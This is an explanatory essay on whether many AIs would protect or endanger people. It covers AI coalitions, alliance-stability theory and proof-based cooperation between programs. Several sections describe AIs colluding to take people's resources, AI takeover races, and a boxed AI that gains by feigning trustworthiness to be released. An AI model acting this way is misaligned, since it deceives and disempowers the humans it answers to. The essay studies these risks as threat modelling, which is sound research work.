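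Ruthenis's own argument is that powerful parties talk to each other faster and more often than they talk to weak ones, so they have more chances to adjust a deal in their favour. He points to oligarchs who hate and fear each other but still exploit the same population.

He illustrates this with a pre-industrial tribe visited by two rival industrial nations. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation against the other in return for protection. The offer is good, and the nation considers it. But before its next meeting with the tribe, it meets its rival many times, and it hints at the offer to win concessions on other matters. The rival gradually works out what is going on and makes a counter-offer better than anything the tribe could offer. The two nations still hate each other, but they reach a deal that leaves the tribe worse off.

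The reader who predicted a counter-coalition of misaligned AIs objected that colonial history did not go like this. The colonisers fought each other, and tribes took sides. The Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, and the reader thought their choice of allies was probably important. Ruthenis asked how often the colonised benefited from playing both sides, and the reader did not claim that they generally had. The history suggests that rivalry among the strong can give the weak some room to bargain without making them safe. Two AIs could also fight each other for years and still agree to take what belongs to people.

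Another commenter doubted that the AIs could negotiate. In the commenter's example, a model assesses a hospital patient's treatment, loses all memory of it, and milliseconds later assesses the stability of a building. It does not know who sent the request or whether anyone is watching. Such a system could not build a relationship with a rival over many meetings, so Ruthenis's argument depends on agents having lasting goals and regular contact.

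*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a blog post replying to Yudkowsky, argues that AIs will probably have better tools for cooperating than people have, and so will probably cooperate more with each other than with people. They might respect checks and balances among themselves but still treat people as a government that nobody can restrain would. The post compares this to the US constitution, which works only because politicians have a limited ability to collude. Its author expects something between unrestrained rule by AIs and ordinary voluntary cooperation, but cannot tell where between the two it will fall.

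### AIs that partly care about people

Ruthenis assumes that none of the AIs cares about people. The reader called this a straw man, because some AIs would probably share human goals at least partly and could form an alliance based on those goals.

Suppose two AIs both want to preserve people, but one wants to remove their capacity for pleasure and the other wants to increase it. The reader suggests a natural compromise of preserving people and leaving that capacity unchanged. Neither AI has the right goals, but their mistakes differ, so an alliance between them could be better for people than either AI alone. If AIs could prove their goals to each other, those that partly cared about people could also find one another more easily. The reader concludes that AIs' ability to cooperate favours humanity.

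This would not leave people in charge. The reader expects them to survive with some power, and how much depends on how strong the friendlier AIs are and how much they care. People could also be members of an alliance. If there are two AIs and humanity, the reader sees no reason in advance to expect the AIs to ally against people rather than one AI to ally with people against the other. But the reader concedes that if AIs become vastly better than people at predicting each other, people will probably have too little power to matter as partners. People can therefore be members only while they control something that an ally needs.

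Yudkowsky and Soares reject the premise that some AIs will care about people in the right way. In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, also from the supplement to their book, they accept that if one AI in ten were good, people might get a tenth of the universe. But they think a good AI is a narrow target, and that current training methods are nowhere near hitting it 10% of the time. If so, a thousand AIs with different strange goals would be no better for people than one.

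The compromise over pleasure works only because both AIs want to preserve people in the sense that humans mean. If each wanted to preserve its own distorted idea of a person, they might agree on something that no human would value. The two sides of the debate mostly disagree about what training produces, and the theory of alliances cannot settle that.

### One aligned AI in ten

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein make a similar case in *The Polarity Problem*, a 2023 draft. They ask whether people would be safer with one superintelligence or many. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning it shares humanity's values. If a single AI defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large number survive, about 10% of them will be on humanity's side.

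Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would probably be safer with many AIs. Even if most AIs were not aligned, people might survive if the aligned ones reached a critical mass, and might have influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

How much this helps depends on the critical mass. Suppose there are 100 equally powerful AIs, each with an independent 10% chance of being aligned.

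| Aligned AIs needed for people to survive | Chance that there are enough |
|---|---|
| 5 | 98% |
| 10 | 55% |
| 15 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.2% |

People are far safer with a large population of AIs than with a single AI if five aligned AIs are enough to protect them. If it takes fifteen or more, a single AI with a 10% chance of being aligned is the better gamble. A large population makes the share of aligned AIs more predictable, which helps people only if the expected share is big enough.

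The table also assumes that the AIs succeed or fail independently. If they share the same flaws, having many of them helps much less. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all 100 are aligned and a 90% chance that none is, so having more AIs adds no safety. The argument is strongest if developers use very different methods.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge another danger, that people could become civilian casualties of a long war among AIs, even if some of the AIs were fighting for them. If such wars were common enough, gambling on one AI might be safer. Their tentative judgement in favour of many AIs therefore depends on lasting conflict being rare.

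Most of their draft asks whether more than one AI would survive in the first place. In their simplest model, the first AI prepares an attack that would permanently disempower its rivals, and the second prepares a defence. A single AI wins if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second AI's development is behind the first's. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the lag is 15 days and a defence takes 3, the second AI is safe after 18 days and both survive. If an attack takes 6 days and the lag is 60, the second AI arrives far too late. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a provisional case that defence will take longer than attack, partly because research on cyberattacks suggests that attackers have the advantage when neither side has invested much. Their model therefore suggests that the safer world of many AIs may not come about unless people act to bring it about,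 for example by shortening the lag.

A blog post, *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), argues more confidently that many AIs will survive, because weaker ones can unite against whichever is ahead. It adds that a rogue AI need not be a catastrophe if enough of the others are aligned and defence is at least about as easy as attack, just as societies contain many criminals without being run by them. But the post also says this protection could wear away, because an AI that uses some of its resources to help people will grow more slowly than one that uses everything to expand. Even a population that starts out mostly aligned could therefore end up hostile or indifferent.

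Its author also suggests that rival AIs might end their stalemate by dividing the universe in proportion to their power on Earth. If nobody represented people in those negotiations, and people had little power of their own, this division would give them almost nothing.

### When the weak have nothing to offer

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, has argued against the hope that AIs will spare people because the AIs use a cooperative decision theory, the kind of reasoning behind acausal trade. An agent that reasons this way can cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, but only because this gets it more of what it wants. Soares gives the example of such an agent playing against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. The agent defects, because the rock will cooperate whatever the agent does.

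People are better partners than the rock only if their behaviour depends on what the AI will do. Suppose an AI is locked in a box, and people will release it if they believe it will give them half the universe. Let t be the chance that they release a trustworthy AI and u the chance that they release a traitor. A trustworthy AI can expect t/2 of the universe, and a traitor can expect u. The AI does better by being trustworthy only if t is more than twice u. If people cannot tell the difference, they release both equally often, and the AI does better by betraying them.

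The smaller the share people ask for, the easier it is to make trustworthiness the better choice for an AI. If people want a share x, an AI does better by being trustworthy when (1 − x)t is greater than u, where t is the chance that people release a trustworthy AI and u is the chance that they release a traitor. If x is 1%, t only has to be slightly greater than u.

Soares is pessimistic even about much smaller requests, such as a single star system, which he puts at about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach. People might be better than chance at judging AIs in general, but each AI cares only whether these particular people can see what it will do. A superintelligence could study them until it was almost certain they could not. Soares thinks it could get the evidence it would need, equivalent to about 75 coin tosses. He also suspects that anyone able to read an AI's mind well enough to trade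 with it could build a friendly AI instead.

This directly challenges Ryo's super-cooperative alliance, in which sparing the weak benefits an AI only if it is likely enough to meet a stronger one that enforces the rule. Soares doubts that such enforcers are common in the universe. Distant aliens who cared about people would have to offer the AI more than it could gain from humanity's resources, and they might prefer to use their own resources for something else.

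Soares grants that an AI might save recordings of human minds to sell to kind aliens later. In that case people would survive because of the aliens' compassion, and the AI's decision theory would have little to do with it. He also grants that a star is easier to get than a galaxy, especially if the AI has diminishing returns. So Soares and Ryo mainly disagree about how likely the enforcer is.

A legal system among AIs might not protect people either. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs could respect each other's property and still take people's, just as a farmer can take his hens' eggs without anyone thinking him a thief. They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, and they expect the human residents to end up with nearly all the real power. Both comparisons assume that people would have as little power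 over AIs as hens and mice have over people.

### Whether people are worth more alive and trading

Some economists and legal scholars think that even a selfish AI would have reasons to leave people with something. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models a superintelligence that wants to acquire as much as it can, and finds that it stops short of taking everything under "surprisingly weak conditions". Thompson draws on three ideas from economics. A ruler who regularly takes a share of what people produce is better off letting them prosper. Rulers who compete for subjects have to treat them better. And people who trade on credit can keep less wealth on hand for a stronger party to seize.

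Goldstein and Peter Salib make a related argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, based on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 designs or 50 repairs, while a person can produce 1 design or 2 repairs. Each repair takes the AI as long as 2 designs, but takes the person as long as half a design. If the AI gives the person 1 design for each repair, both are better off.

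Comparative advantage shows that an AI can do better by trading with people than by ignoring them, but not that trading is better than taking what they have. If the land and electricity that support the person could run another AI, which would make 50 repairs an hour instead of 2, the first AI would gain more by seizing them, unless doing so took too many resources or other AIs would punish it. One of the paper's authors accepts in a forum reply that there are "no guarantees", and that conditions could change until people and AIs had no mutually beneficial trades left.

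## Can a network of alliances leave no member open to attack?

An alliance protects its members completely only if nobody can defeat any of them. In *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, Jackson and Nei (2015) proved that countries cannot maintain this protection for long through alliances that serve only military purposes. They sometimes can if the alliances also bring other benefits, such as trade. The model is about states, but its mathematics applies to any agents that can attack and defend one another.

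### Who can defeat whom

In the model, an alliance is a link between two agents. A can be allied with B, and B with C, even if A and C are not allied. An attack needs an organiser, and only the organiser's allies can join it. The target's allies defend it unless they have joined the attack. The attackers win if

M(C) > γ × M(C′),

where M(C) is the combined strength of the attackers, M(C′) is the combined strength of the target and those of its allies that have not joined the attack, and γ is the defenders' advantage. If γ is 1.6, the attackers need more than 1.6 times the defenders' strength. If γ is below 1, attack is easier than defence. An agent is vulnerable if at least one possible attack on it would succeed.

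Suppose three agents attack a fourth, which has one loyal ally, and each of the five has a strength of 1. The attackers have a combined strength of 3 and the defenders have 2γ, so the target is safe from this attack if γ is at least 1.5.

This test is stricter than collective invulnerability, which covers only attacks by outsiders, because it also covers attacks involving the target's own allies. If everybody is allied with everybody else, there are no outsiders, but any member may still be vulnerable to the rest.

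### When agents would leave the network alone

A network that is safe today may not last if its members want to change it. Jackson and Nei call a network war-stable if it meets three conditions:

- No agent is vulnerable.
- No two agents could form a new alliance that would let them, with the help of their other allies, defeat somebody.
- No agent could drop an alliance without becoming vulnerable.

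The last condition follows from the assumption that maintaining an alliance always has a cost, "however tiny", so agents drop any alliance they do not need. Jackson and Nei also assume that the spoils of a victory are worth more than the cost of an alliance.

They prove that with three or more agents, no network that contains any alliances is war-stable. A network with no alliances is war-stable only if no two agents could together defeat a third. The weakest agent must therefore be able to withstand the two strongest together, which for equally strong agents means that γ is at least 2. The theorem holds however unequal the agents are and whatever advantage defenders have, as long as adding members never weakens a group.

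### Two pairs of allies

A network of four agents shows why. Suppose that A is allied with B, and C with D. Each agent has a strength of 1, and γ is 1.6.

No member is vulnerable at first. If C and D attack A, they have a strength of 2, but A and B defend with a strength of 1.6 × 2, or 3.2. Both alliances are also necessary. If A dropped B, C and D could defeat A by 2 to 1.6.

But C can offer B an alliance. B, C and D can then attack A together, and they win by 3 to 1.6.

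The general proof works the same way. If A needs B, then some group could defeat A if B stood aside. The group's organiser cannot already be B's ally, because B could then join the attack at once and A would already be vulnerable. So the organiser can offer B an alliance. With B's help, the attackers are at least as strong as before, and A has no more defenders than if B had stood aside. Betrayal by any ally that A needs would therefore be fatal.

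Other arrangements of the four agents fail too. In the table, the second number in each score is the defenders' strength multiplied by 1.6.

| Network | How somebody is defeated |
|---|---|
| No alliances | A and B form an alliance and defeat C, 2 to 1.6 |
| One pair, A and B | A and B can already defeat C, 2 to 1.6 |
| Two pairs | C recruits B, and they defeat A with D's help, 3 to 1.6 |
| A ring, in which each agent has two allies | C leads both of A's allies against A, 3 to 1.6 |
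| Everyone allied | Any three can defeat the fourth, 3 to 1.6 |

A larger defensive advantage makes the agents safe but leaves them with no reason to ally. If γ is 3, each of the four can withstand the other three combined, so all four can be allied without anyone being vulnerable. But each then drops its alliances, because it doesn't need them and they take resources to maintain. Jackson and Nei make the same point with a ring of five. Adding one alliance to the ring lets all four of the others attack a member together, and a member that could survive that attack never needed its allies.

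The result is less general if the attackers must all be allied with one another, while the defenders need only be allied with the target. For equally strong agents, there is still no war-stable network with alliances if γ is 1 or more. But if attack is easier than defence (γ below 1), some large networks are war-stable. In one example, each of 16 agents belongs to two groups of four whose members are all allied with each other. Three members of one group can attack the fourth, which has three defenders from its other group. The target and its defenders have a combined strength of 4γ against the attackers' 3, so they win if γ is at least 0.75. If the target dropped one of those defenders, the attackers' advantage would be enough to defeat it, so it keeps all three.

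History fits the looser rule better. Jackson and Nei looked at 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 in which at least one side had three or more countries. In most of these wars, neither side was a fully allied group of three or more countries, and in none of them were both sides fully allied groups of that size. Attacks by AI agents might not need close coordination either, since one agent could pass instructions to many others that had no dealings with each other.

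### What might keep B loyal

B's betrayal of A may be short-sighted. Once A is gone, C is allied with both B and D and can join either to defeat the other. B could easily be the next victim, and it might refuse C's offer if it looked that far ahead. Jackson and Nei's agents consider only the gains from the immediate attack, unlike the farsighted agents in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's 2008 coalition model.

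A binding promise would protect A more reliably. If allies could commit to defending each other and never switching sides, the two pairs would meet all three conditions. C and D could not defeat A without B's help, which they would not get even if B formed a new alliance with C. The theorem therefore depends on allies being free to betray each other, just as the pact between the best shots in the truel did.

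Jackson and Nei look for stability elsewhere, in a reason for B to want A to survive.

### How trade changes the result

In the second version of the model, allies also trade. Mooney (2014), in *Matthew O. Jackson*, quotes Jackson's summary of the original problem: "alliances are costly to maintain if there's no economic incentive". Trade supplies that incentive, so agents keep alliances they do not strictly need for defence, and these provide spare defenders. An agent would also lose trade if it helped to destroy a trading partner.

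Suppose all agents are equally strong and each new trading partner brings less benefit than the last. Each agent then has an ideal number of allies, d. Jackson and Nei prove that a network in which every agent has d allies can be stable in two ways.

One way is for allies not to overlap much. If no two agents have more than k allies in common, the network is stable whenever

γ ≥ (d + 1)/(d − k − 1).

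If each agent has ten allies and any two agents share at most one, γ must be at least 11/8, or about 1.4. If two agents can share five allies, γ must be at least 11/4, or about 2.8. The minimum rises because an organiser that shares more allies with the target can turn more of the target's defenders into attackers. This form of stability does not depend on how much the attackers would gain, because they cannot win.

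The other way is for trade to be worth more than the spoils of an attack. In this version, an attack needs at least two agents, who share the spoils equally, so none can get more than half. If an agent would lose at least that much by losing a trading partner, no ally of the target will join in unless it also gains a new partner. Suppose that conquering A would yield 10. Each attacker would get at most 5, so A's allies won't join an attack for the spoils alone if trade with A is worth 6 to each of them. The network is then stable even if it consists of tight blocs, provided that γ is at least (d + 1)/(d − 1). If each agent has ten allies, this minimum is about 1.2.

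### Before and after 1950

Jackson and Nei compare the model with the history of states since 1816. Their war figures count only conflicts with at least 1,000 deaths. Pacific Standard's *War and Peace … and International Trade* gives the numbers of trading partners from the published version of their paper.

| | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Alliances per country | 2.5 (1816–1950) | 10.5 (1951–2003) |
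| Chance that an alliance still exists five years later | 70% (1816–1950) | 95% (1950–2003) |
| Wars per year for every 10,000 pairs of countries | 5.6 (1820–1959) | 0.5 (1960–2000) |
| Wars per year for every 1,000 countries | 12 (1820–1959) | 4 (1960–2000) |
| Trading partners per country | About 3 (1870) | 17 to 34, depending on the definition |

The earlier period looks like the model without trade. Alliances were few and changed quickly, and wars were frequent. In the later period, alliances were numerous and lasting, and wars were rare. The number of trading partners fits this pattern better than the volume of trade does. Exports made up 11.9% of world output in 1913, just before the First World War, and only 7.1% in 1950, when the long decline in wars was beginning.

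Many other changes happened at about the same time, including the spread of democracy, rising incomes and the invention of nuclear weapons. Jackson and Nei argue that nuclear weapons alone cannot explain the pattern, because their theorem allows for any weapons and any defensive advantage. If every country had weapons good enough to keep it safe, none would need allies. This is a good argument about why alliances lasted but a weaker one about why wars became rare, since nuclear weapons could have prevented wars while countries kept their alliances for other reasons.

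The fall in conflict is also smaller when Jackson and Nei include threats and clashes that killed fewer people. The rate per pair of countries then only halves.

Jackson and Nei's statistical tests support the theory but don't prove it. From 1950 to 2000, each additional trading partner is associated with about 8% lower odds that a country is at war, and ten more partners with less than half the odds. But this estimate is only weakly significant, and it isn't significant when they compare each country with itself over time. Pairs of countries that trade heavily are also much less likely to be at war with each other, partly because war interrupts trade. When Jackson and Nei count only the first year of each war, this second link shrinks by two-thirds and is no longer significant under their stricter method.

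*Militarism and globalization* points out that other research on trade and war is divided. Some studies find that trade restrains conflict, and others that it has sharpened commercial rivalries and sometimes led to fighting. Jackson and Nei cite a study by Martin, Mayer and Thoenig in which two countries were less likely to clash if they traded more with each other, but more likely to clash if they traded more with everyone else. A country with many trading partners is hurt less by losing one of them.

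Trade can also leave an ally unwilling to take sides. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* gives the example of South Korea's dispute with Japan over a group of islands. South Korea's military allies expanded their trade with Japan during the dispute, and the United States, an ally of both countries, took no position on who owned the islands.

### If alliances cost AIs almost nothing

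The theorem assumes that maintaining an alliance takes some resources. AI agents can exchange messages using very few, so they might be able to keep many more allies than states do. If alliances took no resources at all, no agent would have a reason to drop a spare ally, and the proof would no longer work. The networks in which agents have very few allies in common would then be stable even without trade, but they would need a large population. If each agent has ten allies and no two agents share more than one, there must be at least 91 agents.

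When attack is easier than defence (γ below 1), some agent in a network of equally strong agents is always open to attack, even if alliances take no resources to form. Suppose the agent with the most allies has ten. It can lead nine of them against the tenth, which makes ten attackers. The target also has at most ten allies, and one of them is leading the attack, so there are at most ten defenders, including the target. Because attack is easier, the ten attackers win. The same reasoning works for any number of allies.

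This is a serious problem for AI systems if cyberattack is easier than defence, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively suggest. An alliance of equals would then not keep its members safe, though some agents might still be safe if they were much stronger than the rest.

When alliances are easy to form, attacks are also easier to organise. Jackson and Nei test whether a network can withstand one new alliance at a time, and note that letting whole groups form alliances at once can only make stability rarer. AI agents might form dozens of alliances within seconds. If any group could assemble that quickly, an agent would have to be able to withstand everyone else combined, including its own allies, to be safe. In a population of 91 equals, γ would have to be at least 90. A network with little overlap protects its members because their enemies are poorly connected, and fast, easy communication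 could remove that protection.

Speed helps the defenders in one way. A new alliance is most exposed after an outsider learns of it and before it takes effect. States may need months to move troops into place, but AIs might be ready to defend each other before an outsider could react.

Alliances between AIs would probably also use resources and carry risks. Sending messages takes little effort, but a commitment to defend an ally can draw an agent into a damaging fight. Allies may have to share computing power or give each other access to their systems, which creates new ways in for an attacker.

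A very small cost might not matter much in practice. An agent in the model knows everyone's strength exactly, so it can safely drop an ally it does not need. A real agent would be less certain and might keep a few spare allies as insurance. But spare allies help only if an attacker believes they will fight. A thesis by Huang gives the example of Europe in March 1939, when a set of weak or conditional promises emboldened Germany instead of deterring it, because they showed that no ally was both willing and able to step in.

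### What could take the place of trade

AI agents could trade computing power, data or specialised work. They might also benefit from checking each other's results or sharing warnings about attacks. Any of these could stabilise an alliance if it brings a continuing benefit that ends when the partner is defeated, and if that benefit is worth more to each ally than its share of what the partner owns.

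That condition may be harder for AIs to meet than for states. Jackson and Nei observe that a country is a less attractive target if its wealth lies mostly in its people's skills, which a conqueror cannot easily take. An AI's skills, however, are stored in files. A conqueror that copied a trading partner's files could get the partner's services without paying for them, so it would lose very little when the trade ended.

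Trade would protect an AI better if its partners relied on something they could not copy, such as its control of scarce hardware or physical equipment, or the trust of customers who would leave if somebody else took over. An AI might also make its files useless to a thief, for instance by encrypting them or arranging to delete them when attacked. But trade adds little protection for an AI that offers only a skill others could copy.

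### Do defence pacts deter attackers?

An alliance can be worth having even if it leaves its members vulnerable in theory, as long as it makes attacks less likely. Political scientists have looked for this effect in two centuries of data on states, and they disagree about whether it exists.

Supporters of deterrence argue that an attacker confident of beating one state will be less confident of beating several. Campbell (2019), in *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?*, traces the conventional view to work by Ashley Leeds in 2003 and by Jesse Johnson and Leeds in 2011. The 2011 study covered defence agreements worldwide from 1816 to 2001. Countries with defence pacts were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others, according to a summary of the results, *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011).

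The rival "steps to war" theory holds that a pact alarms other states, which respond aggressively. Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015) tested this in *Do Alliances Really Deter* by dividing history into ten-year periods. They recorded whether a state formed an alliance in the fifth year, and compared the amount of conflict before and after. Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* summarises the results for defensive alliances between 1816 and 2000. Up to 1945, new alliances were associated with more military disputes and more wars. After 1945, they were associated with fewer new disputes but no fewer wars.

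Threatened states look for allies, which makes it hard to isolate an alliance's effect on the risk of attack. Suppose a state has a 5% chance of being attacked each year. A neighbour begins to arm, which would raise the risk to 20%, so the state joins a pact that cuts it to 10%. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the alliance would appear to have doubled the risk, although it halved the risk the state would otherwise have faced. Kenwick and colleagues tried to correct for this but acknowledged that they had not fully succeeded, so they did not claim that alliances cause conflict.

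The bias can also make alliances seem better at deterring attacks than they are. As Campbell points out, a state may ally against a powerful neighbour that never meant to attack. The peace that follows will look like successful deterrence. Researchers can measure a neighbour's army and its distance, but they cannot directly measure its intentions.

Leeds and Johnson (2017), in *Theory, data, and deterrence*, replied that their result survives many of Kenwick and colleagues' changes to the method. They argued that the one change that matters may suit a test of the steps-to-war theory but is wrong for a test of deterrence. The steps-to-war theory concerns whether forming an alliance raises tension compared with the years before, while deterrence concerns whether an attacker prefers a target without allies. Both could be true, and Leeds and Johnson accept that deterrence is compatible with parts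 of the steps-to-war theory.

Campbell tried to deal with the bias by jointly modelling whether a state has an ally that would defend it and whether somebody attacks it. This requires a factor that affects alliances but has no direct effect on attacks. Campbell used infant mortality, on the theory that a government under pressure to spend more on public services will seek allies so that it can spend less on defence. Using data from 1816 to 2000, Campbell found that alliances neither deter nor provoke attacks.

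That result is reliable only if the assumption about infant mortality holds. A high rate may also indicate a poor or unstable state, which could attract attackers for other reasons. Campbell controls for income and recent civil war, but these controls may not fully account for poverty and instability. An average effect of zero could also result from pacts deterring attacks in some circumstances and provoking them in others.

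*When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* offers evidence for that last possibility. It uses a formal model to identify which cases can distinguish deterrence from provocation, and concludes that researchers in both camps had included cases that cannot. Its reanalysis of their data suggests that pacts deter when the two sides have a recent history of conflict or alliances, and provoke only when they do not.

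An alliance that fails to deter a challenger does not necessarily make the resulting crisis worse. In *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, Johnson and Wolford (2022) argue that people are often wrong to fear that a state with allies will refuse to back down and so end up at war. Signs that an ally is unreliable may tempt a challenger to start a dispute, but they also encourage the alliance's members to make concessions.

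We can't infer from these studies how often an alliance of AIs would be attacked. AI systems may differ from states, which are few, change slowly, and usually know a good deal about their neighbours. But if a lack of shared history makes a pact provocative, new AI systems may be at particular risk, because many will have had no earlier dealings with the agents their alliance alarms.

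## Can AI agents bind themselves to an alliance?

Much of the case against alliances depends on members being free to betray one another. People who promise loyalty can change their minds, and nobody can read their thoughts beforehand. A program's behavior is determined by its code, which a partner might be able to read before deciding whether to trust the program.

Binding promises matter a great deal to a weak agent. Suppose one AI has a 90% chance of defeating another, and they agree to draw lots at those odds instead of fighting. Without a binding promise, the stronger AI can attack if it loses the draw, and it will win nine times out of ten. This raises its overall chance of getting everything from 90% to 99% and cuts the weaker AI's chance from 10% to 1%.

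### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the others' source code and then acts. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs where no player could do better by submitting a different one while the rest stay the same. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, though the basic idea dates from the 1980s.

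The simplest example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. In the truel, A and B could each submit a program that keeps their pact only with an exact copy of itself. Neither would then have a reason to submit anything else, because the other's program would break the pact and the one who switched would do worse than if both had kept it.

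CliqueBot is very fragile, because two versions written slightly differently defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see whether it cooperates, but two programs that did this would simulate each other forever.

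### Why two FairBots cooperate

Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The opponent can be written in any style or programming language, since only its behaviour matters.

It is not obvious what happens when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, so they might seem to be stuck. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about formal systems that can express statements about their own proofs, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. For two FairBots, the argument runs as follows:

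1. If there is a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, the second will find it and cooperate.
2. If there is a proof that the second cooperates, the first will find it and cooperate.
3. A proof that both cooperate would include a proof about each. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both will.
4. The formal system can prove step 3 just from the two programs' code.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both cooperate.
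6. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and cooperates.

The argument doesn't work for defection, because FairBot never looks for a proof of defection. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program that does. It cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two such programs defect against each other, by the same reasoning with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, even though their rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's. These results surprise most people. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what two FairBot-like programs would do, around 95% wrongly guessed that the programs would defect.

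An alliance whose members trust each other by default could therefore break up when they open their code to one another, while one whose members demand proof would hold. Critch and colleagues advise institutions that expect to reveal their inner workings to switch to demanding proof before they do.

### PrudentBot, and what "unexploitable" means

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects.

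| | Against a copy of itself | Against FairBot | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| **FairBot** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| **PrudentBot** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. All three programs are unexploitable, provided that the formal system that FairBot and PrudentBot use proves only true statements.

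PrudentBot defects against an unconditional cooperator, much as the agent in Soares's example defects against the rock with "cooperate" written on it. To defend this, Barasz and colleagues argue that nobody with a cold would feel obliged to repay the virus for staying mild by going out and infecting friends. But people who would help an alliance of PrudentBots whatever it did would be in the virus's position, and could expect nothing in return.

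The guarantee covers betrayal by a partner, but not an attack on both partners by a third agent. Suppose A and B in the truel run programs that make it impossible for either to break the pact alone. C still eliminates each of them just as often as before, because the programs don't make either ally harder to hit.

An outsider might even attack the allies because of their code. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program would cooperate with one that always defects. TrollBot therefore defects against FairBot and PrudentBot, because neither would cooperate with such a program. More generally, for any program, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one, so no program does best against all opponents. Barasz and colleagues do not expect TrollBot to arise naturally, but someone who wanted to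 destroy an alliance could build an agent that attacks any program whose code commits it to the alliance.

### Agents with limited computing power

The original FairBot can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer could do. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents that can search only proofs up to a certain length. Two FairBots with such a limit still cooperate if the limit is high enough. If it is too low, they miss even obvious facts. In an example from Critch and colleagues, a program limited to proofs of 10 characters cannot prove that a program that always defects will defect.

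Critch and colleagues point out that each agent can finish in a fraction of a second if it starts with the proof that both will cooperate, rather than searching through every possible string of characters, which would take far too long. The agents also don't have to be certain of each other. One variant cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability. Two of these programs both cooperate at least 2q − 1 of the time, which is 90% if q is 95%.

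Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked results of this kind by computer. They also settled what happens when a program that cooperates only if it can prove the other will cooperate meets one that cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect. The first defects and the second cooperates, so the second gets the worst possible result.

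Duclaux and colleagues then let eight programs compete in a simulated population, where those with higher scores became more common. When the programs could read each other fully, every population that started from a random mix ended in full cooperation. That result assumes one answer to an unsolved problem in logic, which affects two of the match-ups. Under the other answer, about 96% of populations reach full cooperation. The simulations only match programs in pairs, so they don't cover an outsider attacking two allies at once.

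### Groups of three or more

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* uses a lemma by James Payor to extend proof-based cooperation to groups. Critch (2023) explains the reasoning in words in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*. The explanation considers a group whose members all cooperate if they can prove the group trustworthy. A group is trustworthy in this sense if a proof that everyone will cooperate would be enough to make everyone cooperate.

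A group is trustworthy if a proof that everyone in it cooperates would lead everyone to cooperate. Suppose the members cooperate whenever there is a proof that the group is trustworthy. If everyone cooperates, the group is trustworthy by definition, so a proof that everyone cooperates can be turned into a proof that the group is trustworthy, and the members would then cooperate. This shows that the group is trustworthy. Because this reasoning is itself a proof, the members do cooperate. The argument takes about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for a proof that first establishes Löb's theorem.

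Proofs may not work for real AI agents, because it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*). An agent can instead simulate its opponent, which doesn't require anyone to understand how the opponent works. Two programs that simulate each other could go on forever, but in 2019 Caspar Oesterheld found a way to prevent this. His program cooperates without simulating its opponent in a small share of cases, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, so all the others do too. However, an opponent that always defects can exploit the program 5% of the time.

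With three players, each program has to simulate two others. If each simulation has a 5% chance of stopping there, it starts 1.9 more on average, so the number of simulations can grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine when they stop. They prove that such programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the others could limit it to.

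In their example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces to share. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects while the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer, and any two lawyers can enforce an equal split, which leaves everyone with 9 after fees. If each pirate's program hires a lawyer when it detects another pirate defecting, a lone defector gets 9 instead of 10, so no pirate gains by defecting alone.

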